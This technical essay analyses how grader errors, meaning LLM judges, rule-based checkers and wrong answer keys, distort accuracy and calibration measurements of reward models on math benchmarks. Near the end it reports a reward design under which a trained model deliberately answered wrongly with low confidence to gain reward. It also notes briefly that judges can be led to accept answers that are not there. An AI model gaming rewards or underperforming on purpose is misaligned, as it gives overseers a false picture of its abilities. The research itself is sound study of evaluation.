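Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that judges tend to accept too many answers. In one of their main examples, Cai and colleagues tested an LLM judge on MATH-500, and it accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.50. The rule-based grader in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.90.

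The two graders could still report similar scores. If a model's true accuracy were 89%, the formula from the first section would give a reported accuracy of 80% with the rules and 78% with the judge. The judge's individual verdicts would be much less reliable, because it would have accepted a third of the wrong answers.

Yan and colleagues also found leniency, especially in larger models. They cite the finding that 71% of the responses in their hard set were wrong, but this is weak evidence on its own because the share of wrong responses before the selection is unknown. The models' accuracies are better evidence. Llama 4 Scout made 515 errors on the hard set, where only 291 responses were correct, so at least 224 of its errors were on wrong responses. Unless many of its outputs had no verdict, it accepted at least 32% of the wrong responses.

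By contrast, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones in the tests by Chernyshev and colleagues. When a team of practitioners had mathematicians and GPT-4o grade o3-mini's answers to 105 questions, the mathematicians accepted 74% and GPT-4o accepted 50%. If the mathematicians were right, GPT-4o rejected at least 32% of the correct answers, close to its 29.9% in the table above. Gupta and Joshi also mention that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model used as a grader, rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones.

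The choice of judge explains part of the disagreement. Chernyshev and colleagues gave every judge the same solutions and prompts, and Qwen's large models were lenient while the proprietary models were strict. Li and colleagues similarly describe general models as more inclusive than trained ones, but one set of their recall figures is probably wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's recall in mathematics is 92% with the 8-token limit and 48% with the long one, although its accuracy is almost the same. In chemistry, its accuracy is identical to two decimal places under both limits, but its recall differs by 11 points.

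A judge's performance also depends on its prompt. Chernyshev and colleagues compared a general instruction to think step by step with a list of specific steps to follow. The list raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for correct and incorrect answers, from 69.1 to 80.7. It lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score from 68.2 to 61.0, largely because that model more often failed to give a clear verdict. The choice of prompt can therefore change which judge looks best, but we can't tell from these scores whether it made a judge more lenient.

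Language-model judges wrongly reject and wrongly accept more answers when problems are harder. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that problems that are hard to solve are also hard to judge. A judge that can't tell whether two complicated expressions are equal may reject the response because it looks different from the reference, or accept it because the reasoning looks convincing, so difficulty alone doesn't predict which error the judge will make.

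Stephan and colleagues also found that judges tend to favor the stronger model even when its answer is wrong. They could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions from simple features of the text, such as how often each part of speech occurs. This kind of bias would make judges lenient toward strong models and strict toward weak ones. It should be weaker when a judge compares an extracted answer with a reference, because a short answer like "45°" has little style to influence the verdict.

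Reference quality is the least tested explanation for judges' errors. Removing the references makes judges less accurate, but none of these studies varied how complete or clear the references were. A vague reference could lead a judge to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, depending on how generously the judge interprets it. Some judges can also be led to accept responses that contain no answer, a risk that error rates on ordinary responses don't measure.

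### Combining rules with a judge

A hybrid grader sends the judge only the responses that the rules reject, which saves computation and gives the judge fewer chances to reject an obviously correct answer. When Huang and colleagues used one small DeepSeek model alone, it rejected 22% of the correct MATH answers. When Math-Verify checked the answers first, the two together rejected 2.4%.

Call the error rates of the rules a₁ and b₁, and let a₂ and b₂ be the judge's error rates on the responses that the rules reject. A hybrid grader rejects a correct answer only if both parts reject it, so

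b = b₁b₂.

It accepts a wrong answer if the rules accept it, or if the rules reject it and the judge then accepts it:

a = a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂.

Adding a judge in this way can lower b but not a. For example, among the 1,000 responses from the first section, the rules rejected 84 of 600 correct answers and accepted 4 of 400 wrong ones. Suppose a judge with b₂ = 25% and a₂ = 3% reviews the 480 rejections.

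| | Rules accept | Only the judge accepts | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 516 | 63 | 21 | 600 |
| Answer wrong | 4 | 12 | 384 | 400 |

The false negative rate falls from 14% to 21/600 = 3.5%, which is 0.14 × 0.25. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 16/400 = 4%, and J increases from 0.85 to 0.925.

b₂ has to be measured on the rejected answers, because these are harder to match than most. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 4.6% of all the correct MATH answers, but 57% of the correct ones that Math-Verify had already rejected. Math-Verify itself rejected 4.9% of the correct answers. Using 57% for b₂ gives a combined rate of 0.049 × 0.57 = 2.8%, the same rate they measured. Using 4.6% would give 0.2%.

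A judge doesn't always improve the grader. J increases only if

(1 − a₁)a₂ < b₁(1 − b₂),

so the judge has less room to help when the rules are already good. The rates from Cai and colleagues illustrate this. Their rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers, so all of them would go to the judge, which would accept 33.6%. Even if that judge recovered every correct answer, J would fall from 0.90 to 0.66.

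Li and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which a lenient general model selects possible matches and a strict trained judge checks them. A response passes only if both accept it. If a₂ and b₂ are now the second judge's error rates on responses the first has accepted, the combined false positive rate is a₁a₂ and the combined false negative rate is b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂. This arrangement suits a test in which accepting wrong answers is the bigger problem.

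Training time also affects the choice of grader. Huang and colleagues' hybrid grader made training take 25.7% longer. Gupta and Joshi put the extra time for TinyV at 6% per training step.

### Who checks the judge?

Many published error rates for rule-based graders depend on a language-model judge. When Huang and colleagues report that Math-Verify rejects 5% of correct MATH answers, "correct" means that GPT-4o judged the answer equivalent to the reference. If GPT-4o wrongly accepts an answer that the rules reject, that rejection is right but still counts toward the 5% as a false negative. If both reject a correct answer, the 5% leaves out a real false negative.

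A small error rate in the labels can distort the measured false negative rate. In the example above, the rules correctly rejected 396 wrong answers. If the judge supplying the labels accepted 5% of those and made no other mistakes, it would add about 20 apparent false negatives to the 84 real ones. The measured false negative rate would then be 104/620, or 17%, instead of 14%.

The kappa of 0.93 is based on labels from two people who checked 200 responses from each of five datasets. They had the same written instructions as GPT-4o, so their agreement with it shows that GPT-4o applied the chosen standard much as people would, but doesn't show that the standard was right.

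The sample also contained few correct answers that Math-Verify rejected, which are the cases that determine b. Judging by the rates for the strongest model's responses, the 200 MATH responses would include only about 8. GPT-4o could have mislabeled half of those and still agreed with the annotators on 98% of the sample. It is also more likely to err on such answers than on a plain integer.

Training can also make a judge's evaluation circular. Huang and colleagues selected their judge's training examples by agreement with GPT-4o, then tested the judge against GPT-4o's labels. Any mistake that GPT-4o made consistently would count as correct in both training and testing. The benchmarks from Yan, Li and Chernyshev and their colleagues avoid this problem because people decided the labels, although language models helped choose some of the cases.

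Xu and colleagues manually checked 200 answers, only ones that both of their judges had accepted, and confirmed 99.5% of them. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, but the judges clearly accepted few wrong answers.

Requiring both judges to accept an answer makes wrong acceptances rarer but wrong rejections more common, and both judges can also miss the same correct answer. If one in ten of the 139,000 answers that the judges did not both accept was correct, about 45% of PRIME's rejections would be mistakes, instead of 38.5%.

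## What if the answer key is wrong or the right answer was luck?

Comparing answers more accurately doesn't help when the key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Allan brings 5 balloons to the park and Jake brings 6. Jake then buys 3 more there, and the question is how many balloons Jake brought to the park. The correct answer is 6, but the key lists 9.

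Suppose a reward model solves this problem easily. It gives 95% confidence to a response of 6 and 5% to a response of 9.

| Response | Confidence | Truth | Grader's verdict | Squared error against the truth | Squared error against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | correct | rejects | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 9 | 0.05 | wrong | accepts | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The grader compares both responses with the key correctly, but gets both verdicts wrong because the key is wrong. The reward model therefore looks confidently wrong twice. A reward model that couldn't solve the problem and gave both responses 50% would have a squared error of 0.25 on each, and would score better than the one that judged both responses correctly.

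### Incomplete keys and broken problems

Some answer keys contain only valid answers but leave others out. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 18 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the complete answer, every pair with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). The judge, GPT-5 mini, rejected this answer because its instructions were to treat the key as correct.

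A typing mistake can have the same effect. *ASyMOB* (2025) found an answer key in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, that should be ½√x but has a comma between ½ and √x. A rule-based grader reads the key as a list of two answers and rejects the correct answer, ½√x.

Sometimes the problem itself is faulty. Ballon and colleagues found 61 problems that had lost their pictures or depended on them. For 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information, and GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong.

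LLM judges tend to accept the answer key, though they could in principle detect that it is wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had language models look for reasoning errors in solutions to physics questions. Without a reference answer, Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When the prompt presented that wrong answer as known to be correct, the model flagged only 19%. Seven models also flagged sound solutions more often, by 58 percentage points on average, when the prompt presented a wrong answer as correct. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they identified a particular step in the reasoning as wrong.

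### How many keys are wrong?

In GSM8K, the grade-school set, probably 1% of the answer keys or a little more are wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) compared answers from OpenAI's o3 with the keys to 1,000 randomly chosen test problems, examined the disagreements, and found 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports further invalid problems that an earlier revision of GSM8K had missed. A specialist in mathematics assessment reviewed them. Many of the wrong keys treat a percentage change as if it were the same amount every year. A machine worth $10,000 that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $8,100 after two years, but a key with this mistake would give $8,000.

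Such errors can spread to newer benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of test answers to find suspicious questions, then checked them by hand. A multiple-choice version of GSM8K had inherited wrong answer keys from the original. One question could be read two ways, and 107 of 134 models chose a different reading from the one used in the key.

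The evidence on MATH is less direct. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad sets and mark the first error. In fewer than 1% of cases, the experts found no error in a solution whose final answer supposedly disagreed with the key. Most of these cases came from the olympiad sets, so wrong keys seem to be rare in MATH. However, the experts could see the reference solutions, which may have made them less likely to question a key.

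Ballon and colleagues found wrong keys in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, while studying judges. They sampled 100 of the 338 GPT-5 responses on which two judges disagreed. Two mathematicians, with help from several language models, traced 11 of the disagreements to wrong or incomplete keys and 3 to badly posed problems. If the same proportion holds for all 338 disagreements, about 37 of the 4,181 problems tested (0.9%) had bad keys. The true share is probably higher, because the judges would not have disagreed when a bad key led both to reject a correct answer.

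Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, has far more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check each question, compared the key with eight attempts by each of several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, sometimes only in the explanation, and left 689 as uncertain. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 36.8% had invalid keys, so the share among all the mathematics questions is lower. One invalid key was a formula in n for the dimension of a space, and computing the dimension for small n showed that the formula was wrong.

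According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's makers released the most recent revision on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. It is meant for researchers whose models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where flawed questions keep scores from rising. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the answer keys incorrect or unphysical.

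Most of these audits found at least some of the errors by looking for places where models disagreed with the key. They are therefore likely to miss errors in the key that the models also make, and in those cases a wrong answer counts as correct.

Zhai and colleagues also measured the effect on calibration, using models' stated confidence in their own answers. On questions with a revised problem or key, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. On the full set, the error fell from 45 to 36. Some of the improvement came from clearer problems rather than better keys. An error of 28 is still large, so flawed questions explain only part of the model's overconfidence.

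### Are comparison errors easier to fix?

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang argue that grader errors are often "fixable engineering issues", while annotation errors, such as wrong answer keys, are a persistent bottleneck. They studied both because earlier work had found that a model could learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, and they suspected that many of the "wrong" answers were correct.

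The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhu and Kang checked 20 by hand and found 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, and used Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge to find responses that matched any of them. They checked the judge's decisions in samples of 100, improving its prompt when they found mistakes, until a new sample contained none. That puts the judge's error rate below about 3%.

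Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, which left 12,769. Like the 38.5% from Xu and colleagues, this is a share of rejected answers, not a false negative rate. It is also only an estimate of how many were correct. The pipeline removed responses that matched a wrong answer if GPT-5 Pro had listed it as valid. That didn't matter to Zhu and Kang because they only needed the remaining answers to be wrong. The pipeline may also have missed some correct answers, because a random sample of 20 would include 8 or more correct answers only about 1% of the time if the true share were 16.4%. Training on the remaining answers gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on clean data.

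Their figures show that comparison errors were also common. GPT-5 Pro found incomplete keys for 9.0% of the dataset, so comparison errors must account for at least 7.4 of the 16.4 points. Their evidence that annotation errors persist comes mainly from another field. They checked 600 examples from a dataset of database queries and corrected 372.

On ordinary math problems, comparison errors seem to be a larger problem than wrong answer keys. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected about 5% of correct MATH answers, while wrong keys affect roughly 1% of GSM8K and seem rare in MATH. Xu and colleagues attributed 87,000 rejections to comparison errors, and their two judges noticed only three wrong keys, though the judges weren't looking for them. On Humanity's Last Exam, wrong keys probably matter more.

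Many comparison errors are fixable, as Zhu and Kang say. In the sample from Ballon and colleagues, 14 disagreements came from errors in the dataset. In the rest, Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade this benchmark, was wrong 96.4% of the time. Replacing it with GPT-5 mini would remove nearly all of those errors, but it wouldn't repair any of the 11 bad keys. A better grader can be used on every problem at once, but someone who can solve the problem has to correct each key.

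But researchers often don't make the fixes, as the strict string matching in *Auditing the Judge* shows. Other comparison errors, such as those over rounded answers, are partly annotation problems that programming alone can't fix, because the math problem or the answer key has to specify the required precision.

### Correct answers with faulty steps

Even when the answer key is correct, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain a faulty step. They used solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models and annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics.

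| Problems | Solutions with a correct final answer | Share with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

Three experts had to agree on where the first error was, or that there was none. If they didn't, up to two more experts joined. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. The share of faulty solutions rose with difficulty for every model.

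These figures are from 2024, and they don't measure luck alone. The experts also counted missing justifications as errors, and a solution can contain a false statement that its answer doesn't depend on. Yeadon and colleagues separated these cases in their study of newer models. Of 154 physics solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. In 8, the error was in an abandoned attempt or the model later repaired it. In 7 it was in a side remark, and in 7 it was a slip in calculation or algebra that didn't change the answer. Only 2 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the model had to count how many values in a list were below 14. It wrongly concluded that two of them were equal, when they were about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

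Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied shortcuts instead of errors. They define a "hack" as a solution that reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or extending a pattern on a problem meant to test a derivation. Three language models voted on whether each solution took a shortcut, without seeing the key. In mathematics, the models flagged 0.5% of all solutions to easy problems, including wrong ones, 38.3% to competition problems and 41.3% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Among correct answers to competition and exam problems in all subjects, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

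Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts identified. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. At those rates, it would undercount hacks only if more than about 30% of solutions were hacks, and would overcount them if fewer were. The panel flagged almost nothing on easy problems, so the rates can't be the same everywhere, but the smaller figures still aren't safe lower bounds.

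A hack can also be sound. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer correct.

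### Why justified distrust looks like underconfidence

Suppose a process reward model gives 100 solutions a score of 0.2 each. Experts read them and find that 20 are sound, so the score is correct as a probability of sound reasoning. Of the 80 unsound solutions, 30 happen to end in the correct answer. A grader that checks only final answers accepts 50 of the 100, so the reward model appears underconfident by 30 percentage points. Another reward model that ignored the reasoning and gave all 100 solutions a score of 0.5 would appear perfectly calibrated.

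But if the score is supposed to predict whether the final answer is correct, 0.2 is too low. So how well calibrated the score is depends on what "correct" means.

The training labels don't always determine which meaning applies. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) define a solution as correct only if every step is correct, but they train their process reward model on whether the final answer is correct. A solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step is therefore labeled error-free. If the trained model gives that solution a high score, the score matches the training label but is wrong by the paper's definition.

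### Defining "correct" before the test

A calibration study therefore has to decide in advance whether "correct" means that the answer matches the key, that the answer is true or that the reasoning is sound. The choice should depend on what the confidence is supposed to mean. For an outcome reward model used to choose answers, the natural definition is that the final answer is true. The study then needs to check its keys, but it can count lucky answers as correct. For a process reward model whose scores are supposed to reflect the validity of each step, the study needs people to read the steps rather than rely on final answers. Matching the key is the easiest definition to apply, but a study that uses it measures how well the reward model predicts the key, including the key's mistakes.

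Researchers should also decide beforehand how to handle ambiguous problems and incomplete keys, and they should check the keys without looking at the reward model's scores. If they recheck a key only when the reward model was confident and the grader rejected the answer, every correction will improve the reward model's results, while wrong keys that happened to agree with the model will stay in the data. Checking a random sample of all the problems avoids this bias.

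## How much do grader errors distort a measure of confidence?

Grader errors alone can make a perfectly calibrated reward model appear to have an ECE of 0.09. The size of the distortion depends on the grader's false positive rate a, its false negative rate b, and the mix of confidence levels in the test.

The calculation is exact if the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, the grader must reject the same share of correct answers at 95% confidence as at 20%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) makes this assumption to study calibration tests whose labels come from fallible people, such as doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. Real graders meet this assumption only approximately, and error rates that vary with confidence can have quite different effects.

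### Observed accuracy at each confidence level

Let m(c) be the true accuracy of the responses with confidence c. The grader accepts a share 1 − b of the correct ones and a share a of the wrong ones, so

observed accuracy at c = (1 − b) × m(c) + a × (1 − m(c)) = a + J × m(c),

where J = 1 − a − b. This is the formula from the first section, applied to one confidence level at a time.

For a calibrated model, m(c) = c. The apparent gap between observed accuracy and confidence is then

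a + Jc − c = a − (a + b)c.

The gap is negative, making the model look overconfident, whenever c is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.01 and b = 0.14, that includes every confidence above 7%. The error floor, the ECE that a calibrated model will show, is the average of |a − (a + b)c| over all responses. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, the floor is b times the average confidence, which for a calibrated model equals b times the accuracy.

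Suppose a calibrated model has scored 1,000 responses at three confidence levels, and the grader has a = 0.01 and b = 0.14.

| Confidence | Responses | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 0.8175 | −0.1325 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

The measured ECE is 0.5 × 0.1325 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.094, although the true ECE is 0. The most confident group contributes 70% of the measured ECE.

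A lenient grader, such as the LLM judge that Cai and colleagues tested (a = 0.336 and b = 0.162), produces a different pattern. With that judge, the same calibrated model would look overconfident by 14 points at a confidence of 0.95 and underconfident by 24 points at 0.2, for an ECE of 0.127. This distortion would not show up in the reported accuracy, which would be 68.5% instead of 69.5% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

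Testing more responses reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias. Hanada and Futami point out that averaging several labels or taking a majority vote doesn't generally remove it either. If three graders made independent mistakes at b = 0.14, a majority vote would still reject 5.3% of correct answers. Real graders would probably do worse, because many share parsing code and fail on the same answers.

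For a model that isn't calibrated, the apparent gap has two parts:

apparent gap = J × (true gap) + a − (a + b)c.

The second part is the gap that a calibrated model would show. If only 85% of the responses at 0.95 are correct, the model is overconfident by 10 points but appears overconfident by 0.85 × 10 + 13.25 = 21.75 points. If a model is underconfident, the two parts have opposite signs and offset each other, so its measured ECE can be lower than the floor, or even 0.

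### High confidence is hard to test

Observed accuracy peaks at a + J = 1 − b, when every answer in a group is correct. With b = 0.14, a large group's observed accuracy will never exceed 86%, regardless of the reward model. This grader can't be used to test a claim of 99% confidence, which would look badly overconfident even if it were exactly right.

Knowing that the grader makes mistakes isn't enough to correct for them. We also need a precise estimate of its false negative rate, b. Responses that are 99% correct have an observed accuracy of 0.8515 if b is 14%, and responses that are 95% correct have the same observed accuracy if b is 10.4%. To tell a 1% response error rate from a 5% one, we would need to know b to within about 3 points. Huang and colleagues measured false negative rates from 8% to 22% for a string-matching grader across four math datasets.

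This matters because people are most likely to act on answers with the highest confidence, for example by using them without checking. Such answers are wrong five times as often at 95% accuracy as at 99%.

Because of this ceiling, if the grader accepts 98% of the answers in a large group and its error rates are constant, b can't be more than 2%.

### The Brier score

Let v be the grader's verdict, coded 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Since v² = v, the squared error is

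(c − v)² = c² + (1 − 2c)v.

Replacing the truth with the verdict changes only the last term. The average verdict at confidence c differs from the true accuracy by a − (a + b)m(c), so the Brier score changes by

E[(1 − 2c)(a − (a + b)m(c))],

where E is the average over all responses.

The factor 1 − 2c is negative for confidences above 0.5 and positive below, so false negatives make the Brier score worse for confident responses and better for doubtful ones. In the three-group example, grader errors in the most confident group add 0.060 to the score, those in the middle group add 0.005, and those in the least confident group subtract 0.002. The total rises from 0.128 to 0.190, so about a third of the measured score comes from grader errors.

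A model that gives every response a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the verdicts are. Grader error thus reduces an informative model's measured advantage over this baseline, in this case from 0.122 to 0.060.

### Why AUROC falls as models improve

True AUROC compares a random correct response with a random wrong one, but AUROC measured with a grader compares a random accepted response with a random rejected one. How much this matters depends on how many responses the grader puts in the wrong group. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The negative predictive value (NPV), or one minus the false omission rate, is the share of rejected responses that are wrong.

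A random pair of one accepted and one rejected response falls into one of four cases, because the grader can be right or wrong about each response. A is the true AUROC, with ties counted as half.

| Accepted response | Rejected response | Share of pairs | Chance that the accepted one has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | PPV × NPV | A |
| wrong | correct | (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV) | 1 − A |
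| correct | correct | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1)(A − 0.5).

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states an equivalent relation for training a classifier on corrupted labels.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the grader accepts no wrong responses (a = 0) but rejects 14% of correct ones (b = 0.14). It rejects the 300 wrong responses and 98 of the correct ones. PPV is 1 and NPV is 300/398 = 0.754, so a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.5 + 0.754 × 0.40 = 0.80.

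Now suppose the language model is much better and gets 980 right, and the grader is better too, with b = 0.02. The grader rejects the 20 wrong responses and about 20 correct ones, so NPV is only about 0.5. A true AUROC of 0.90 becomes an observed AUROC of 0.70. The reward model rightly gives high confidence to most of the correct answers that the grader rejected, but each one lowers its observed AUROC. Even a reward model that ranked every correct response above every wrong one would have an observed AUROC of only 0.75.

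These are the observed values for a true AUROC of 0.90 when the grader never accepts a wrong answer:

| True accuracy | b = 2% | b = 5% | b = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 98% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

A grader that was good enough for models from a few years ago may therefore be inadequate for current ones, even if its error rates haven't changed. The ECE floor also rises with accuracy, but much less sharply. At b = 5%, it rises from 0.025 at 50% accuracy to 0.049 at 98%.

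On very hard problems, false positives cause the same problem. If only 10% of answers are correct and the grader accepts 5% of the wrong ones, then 45 of every 145 accepted answers are wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.78.

The factor PPV + NPV − 1 is the same for every reward model tested on the same responses with the same grader, so constant error rates don't change which one has the highest AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) concludes that AUROC is "noisy but unbiased" when errors are random and independent of the confidence method. This probably means that the ranking of methods is unbiased, since the AUROC value itself shrinks toward 0.5. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits earlier work with showing a similar result for training, that optimizing AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the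 same best model as optimizing it on clean ones.

Grader errors shrink the differences between reward models. In the example with 98% accuracy, true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 would be measured as 0.70 and 0.68, a difference that is much easier to mistake for chance.

### When predicting the grader pays better than predicting the truth

As the first section explained, squared error is lowest when a model's output equals the share of solutions the grader accepts. A model therefore gets the best Brier score by predicting the grader's verdict, which means giving a confidence of a + Jp to a response whose true probability of being correct is p. In the three-group example, that model would give confidences of 0.8175, 0.52 and 0.18 instead of the calibrated model's 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2.

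| Measure | Calibrated model | Model that predicts the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ECE against the truth | 0 | 0.094 |
| ECE against the grader | 0.094 | 0 |
| Brier score against the truth | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| Brier score against the grader | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| AUROC against the truth | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| AUROC against the grader | 0.768 | 0.768 |

The second model is underconfident by more than 13 points on half of its responses, but the test shows perfect calibration. A researcher choosing between the two by ECE or Brier score would pick the wrong one. AUROC wouldn't help, because both models rank the responses in the same order.

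The same thing can happen when someone adjusts a model's confidence to fit graded data. Adjusting the calibrated model until its measured ECE was 0 would turn it into the second model. In experiments with partly simulated data, Hanada and Futami found that recalibrating a model against noisy labels can make its calibration against the true labels worse.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, worked mainly with medical images and found that calibration methods are more susceptible to label noise than training is. Based on the formula, one possible reason is that moving a probability from 0.95 to 0.82 doesn't change which class the classifier picks, but it makes the probability wrong by 13 percentage points.

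Training a language model to state its own confidence creates the same incentive. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study rewards that depend on both the verdict and the stated confidence c. One of them gives 1 − (1 − c)² for an answer marked correct and −c² for one marked wrong. If an answer has probability q of being marked correct, the expected reward is 2qc − c², which is highest at c = q. The proof assumes an accurate evaluator, and Tan and colleagues list evaluation noise as a limitation because it "may seep into confidence estimates". With a = 0.01 and b = 0.14, a model that correctly assigns an answer a 95% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 82%.

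With that reward, the model still does best by answering correctly, because its best expected reward is q², which increases with the true probability of being correct as long as J is positive. Some other rewards can favor deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence near 0. Doubling the penalty terms does this whenever the chance of being marked correct is below 50%. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with the doubled penalty on DeepMath-103K, where it would otherwise have solved roughly 40% to 50% of the problems, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. A grader with b = 14% and a = 0 would make this problem somewhat worse, because a deliberate wrong answer would earn more reward on any problem with a true chance of success below 0.5/0.86 = 58%.

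### Comparing the floor with published results

Three studies report calibration on math problems in enough detail for a rough comparison. When a = 0, the floor can be calculated from the accuracy that the grader reports:

floor = reported accuracy × b/(1 − b).

A plausible range for b is about 5% to 14%. Huang and colleagues found the lower rate for Math-Verify on MATH and the higher rate, an average, for a string-matching grader.

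Park and colleagues tested the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on partial solutions written by six language models. They don't name a grader when they describe how they counted correct completions. MATH-500 answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, while AIME answers are whole numbers.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured the confidence of a 26-billion-parameter judge. The judge reads a problem and a response, without the reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They used this probability as the reward for training a small Qwen model on the harder MATH problems, and compared it with Math-Verify's verdicts on the small model's answers.

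Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measured a language model's confidence in its own answers, again with Math-Verify as the grader. Their model ends each response with a reserved token for either high or low confidence. Its confidence is the probability of the high-confidence token relative to the low-confidence one. They tested it on seven sets of problems, including MATH-500 and three years of AIME.

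The table compares some of the reported errors with the floor. For Park and colleagues' results, it approximates the average success rate of each language model's partial solutions by the model's accuracy on full solutions.

| Study and test | Reported accuracy | Reported ECE | Floor at b = 5% | Floor at b = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
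| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Park and colleagues, R1-Qwen-7B on AIME | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard MATH problems | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Fan and colleagues, before training, average of seven sets | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Fan and colleagues, after training, DeepScaleR | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues, after training, MATH-500 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | impossible |
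| Fan and colleagues, after training, AIME 2025 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The entry "impossible" follows from the ceiling, since a grader with b = 14% can't report an accuracy of 95%.

For process reward models, the table is consistent with the first section's rough estimate that grader error could explain most of the ECE for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 but very little of it on AIME. If b were 5%, more than half of the ECE for Qwen2.5-7B would remain. If b were 14%, the floor would exceed the reported ECE, and the reward model would actually be underconfident. For Llama-3.2-1B, even the errors from string matching would account for only 0.04 of the 0.28 ECE.

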